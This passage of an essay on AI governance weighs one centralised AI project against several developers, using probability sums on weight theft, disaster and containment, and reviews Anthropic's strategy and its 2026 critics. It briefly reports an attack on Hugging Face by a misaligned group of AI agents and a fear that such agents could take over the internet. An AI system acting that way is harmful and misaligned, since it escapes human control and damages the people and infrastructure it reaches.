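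Hastings-Woodhouse would also give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. This would preserve some variety of methods. But teams that share leaders, a budget and models are less independent than separate organisations. OpenAI's Superalignment team showed how easily an internal team can lose its share of computing power. A project this powerful might also start to ignore its own board.

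### Guarding the weights

A single project would have fewer sets of weights to protect and could draw on the government's security expertise. The highest security levels are so demanding that it would be much easier to reach them once than five times. Davidson and Hadshar agree that one project's weights would be harder to steal, but expect that the project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project might be harder to defend than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings. The government could also help several companies with their security, or require them to improve it.

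Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights. One critic of the note guessed that three companies might each have a 33% chance of losing theirs, since the thieves would have to divide their efforts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Three companies would be safer than the single project only if each had less than about a 21% chance of losing its weights, assuming that any one company's model would be worth as much to the thieves as the single project's. A clever thief would also start with the least secure company, so a high average standard of security would not help much.

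Several companies could hire the same security organisation. That would improve security at the weakest of them, but a flaw in the organisation's methods would expose them all.

### Five developers and one

More developers mean more chances of both accidents and discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers work independently, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a 20% chance of finding a good containment method.

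- The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.
- The chance that at least one finds a good method is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

With one developer, the chance of a disaster would be 2% and the chance of a discovery 20%. Having five makes a disaster nearly five times as likely and a discovery more than three times as likely.

Suppose instead that the outcomes are fully correlated, because all five developers train their models the same way and try the same ideas. Then either all of them cause a disaster or none does, and the same is true of finding the method. The chance of a disaster is then 2% and the chance of finding the method is 20%, the same as with one developer.

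Real labs are somewhere in between. They read the same research, use similar chips and hire each other's staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at his own company. This suggests that failures are fairly strongly correlated. Discoveries may be less so, since a good idea often comes from one person or team. If so, the figures that assume independence exaggerate the danger of having five developers more than they exaggerate the benefit.

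A discovery protects only the developer that made it unless that developer shares it. Suppose the good method cuts a developer's chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%, and that it always arrives in time to be useful. With independent outcomes, the results are:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Five developers that keep their methods secret | 8.2% |
| Five developers that share their methods | 4.8% |
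| One developer that relies on its own research | 1.7% |
| One developer that uses the work of five independent research groups | 1.0% |

Sharing removes a large part of the risk, but on these numbers five developers that share are still more dangerous than one working alone. They are safer only if the danger without the method is great and the method is nearly perfect. For example, if each developer had a 50% chance of disaster without the method and none with it, the chance of at least one disaster would be 32% with five developers that shared and 40% with one.

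In the table, disaster is least likely with many research groups and one developer. Research groups that train no frontier models might be less likely to find a good method, as the labs argue. But even if each group's chance of finding one fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of disaster would be only 1.4%. The developer would have to give the groups enough access to do useful work, and adopt what they found.

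If all five developers adopt the same method and it has a hidden flaw, the flaw can cause failures at all five at once. The table does not account for this risk, known as common-cause failure. Developers that share a method therefore need somebody to keep testing it, and preferably a few other developers who still use a different one.

The example also counts one developer's disaster as a disaster for everyone, and people who discussed the Forethought note disagreed about whether it would be. A critic thought attacking humanity was much easier than defending it, so an aligned model would help little if somebody else built a misaligned one three months later. Someone who favoured having several projects replied that one responsible lab could rescue the rest by publishing a good alignment method, or by showing in experiments that ordinary training produces models that seek power. The critic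 doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. The supporter granted that one bad developer might outweigh a good one once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. The supporter later guessed that two projects would be better than either one or six.

### One company at each stage

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that slowing AI down would be easiest if the industry had few companies at each stage of production but different companies at different stages. Such an industry would have high horizontal integration, meaning that companies doing the same job merge or cooperate, and low vertical integration, meaning that one company rarely does several successive jobs in making a product.

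In AI Impacts' hypothetical example, one company makes the chips, a second maintains the operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains the basic models and a fifth refines them. None of them has a direct competitor to race against. If one decides that AI is becoming too dangerous, it can make progress harder for the other four, because they can't replace it. AI Impacts doubts that any of the five could stop development completely, since there are several ways to make progress.

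If each of five companies independently had a 30% chance of being cautious enough to object, the chance that at least one would object would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% for a single company that did everything. But any of the five could also cause delays for worse reasons, such as to demand more money.

Giving security and containment to separate companies would add further stages of this kind. The lab would then need the containment company's cooperation, which could be useful even if that company was no better at the technical work than the lab's own staff. But this works only if the lab can't easily replace the company. If ten containment companies were competing for business, a lab could hire the least demanding, which is a reason to have very few of them.

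The chip industry gives some reason for doubt. NVIDIA and ASML dominate their stages of production, but so far the main restrictions on their sales have come from governments, not from the companies' own worries about AI. A company that can slow AI development because it is irreplaceable won't necessarily want to. Competition law is another obstacle. AI Impacts points out that it is usually stricter about mergers between competitors than about mergers between a company and its supplier, because it is based on the assumption that faster progress and lower prices are good.

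A single leading developer would also be easier to coordinate with than many. AI Impacts quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's speculation that DeepMind once hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could take their time checking things. That approach would depend on those leaders staying cautious.

### Anthropic's reason for building

Anthropic is the best-known attempt to make AI safer by building it. In a statement of its core views, the company wrote that its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and were not confident that it would go well. Anthropic might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but it expected a fast one and thought it had to prepare for that.

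This assumes that others will build powerful AI anyway. A careful company then has to do more than make its own models safe, because its rivals' models could still cause a disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals by publishing safety methods for others to adopt, publishing detailed accounts of risks for the public to examine, and competing for staff. When people turn down other companies because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that once a few people have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in adopting the practice.

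Amodei admits a tension in this plan, since a leading company has more influence over the others but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the plan still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

The five illustrative developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Adding a safety-focused sixth with a 1% chance raises the overall risk from 9.6% to 10.5%. The newcomer offsets this increase if its example cuts each rival's chance to about 1.8%. If the extra competition instead raises each rival's chance to 2.2%, the overall risk reaches 11.4%. The case for a safety-focused developer therefore depends on fairly small changes in how other companies behave, which are very hard to measure.

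Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences its rivals. Sam Altman promised to admit embedded examiners soon after Amodei did, though the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI other reasons to invite outsiders in.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted AI to advance more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, including at Anthropic, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned so little from the models of the time, and he compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers could learn a great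 deal from the models of 2026 if they had another year or two.

If extra time has become so valuable, though, whatever Anthropic did to bring about today's models sooner may also have left less time before more dangerous ones. Whether it did depends partly on how much slower its rivals would have been without Anthropic, which nobody knows.

### The critics and the November statement

Some of Anthropic's critics say its leaders gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward, then released models that did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race. He added that the company was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion, and he questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection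 applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because he would still have to answer to investors.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated aims. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Amodei's reply. Amodei called the spending ordinary business that came before his call to slow down, and accepted that the company could have handled some of the other things better, including the remark. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting California's safety law when regulation was unpopular and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. He thought these decisions far outweighed Calvin's list.

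The costly decisions are decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of profit. They are weaker evidence that its presence makes the industry safer, because a company can give up revenue and still speed up a race. Mowshowitz thinks the verdict depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic looks good if careful work with roughly today's methods is enough, but if the problem is much harder, the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

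In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares is unsure whether a developer can morally build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that it expects to do so more safely than its competitors. But he is confident that any developer who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Amodei's call for speed limits is a step in the right direction, but it is an open question how hard Anthropic will push for limits that would end its lead.

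On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a protest against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

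The charge about weakened pledges refers to a change in February 2026. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's objection that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, predicts that the new policy will have some influence on the company but points out that Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. The facts here support the critics, because a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing.

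The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In October somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it was perhaps no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the Californian law than the one that passed.

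The statement's signatories include Nate Soares, the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. A few, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have run or founded AI companies. Agreement among such different people is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they could hardly agree on what should replace Anthropic. The statement describes Anthropic and its rivals as racing, and complains that only Anthropic trades on a reputation for safety. It does not claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than the others.

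Constantin says that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the signatories share a fear of any company that comes to see its own power as good for everyone. That worry applies even more strongly to a single safety-focused project, because it would have no rivals.
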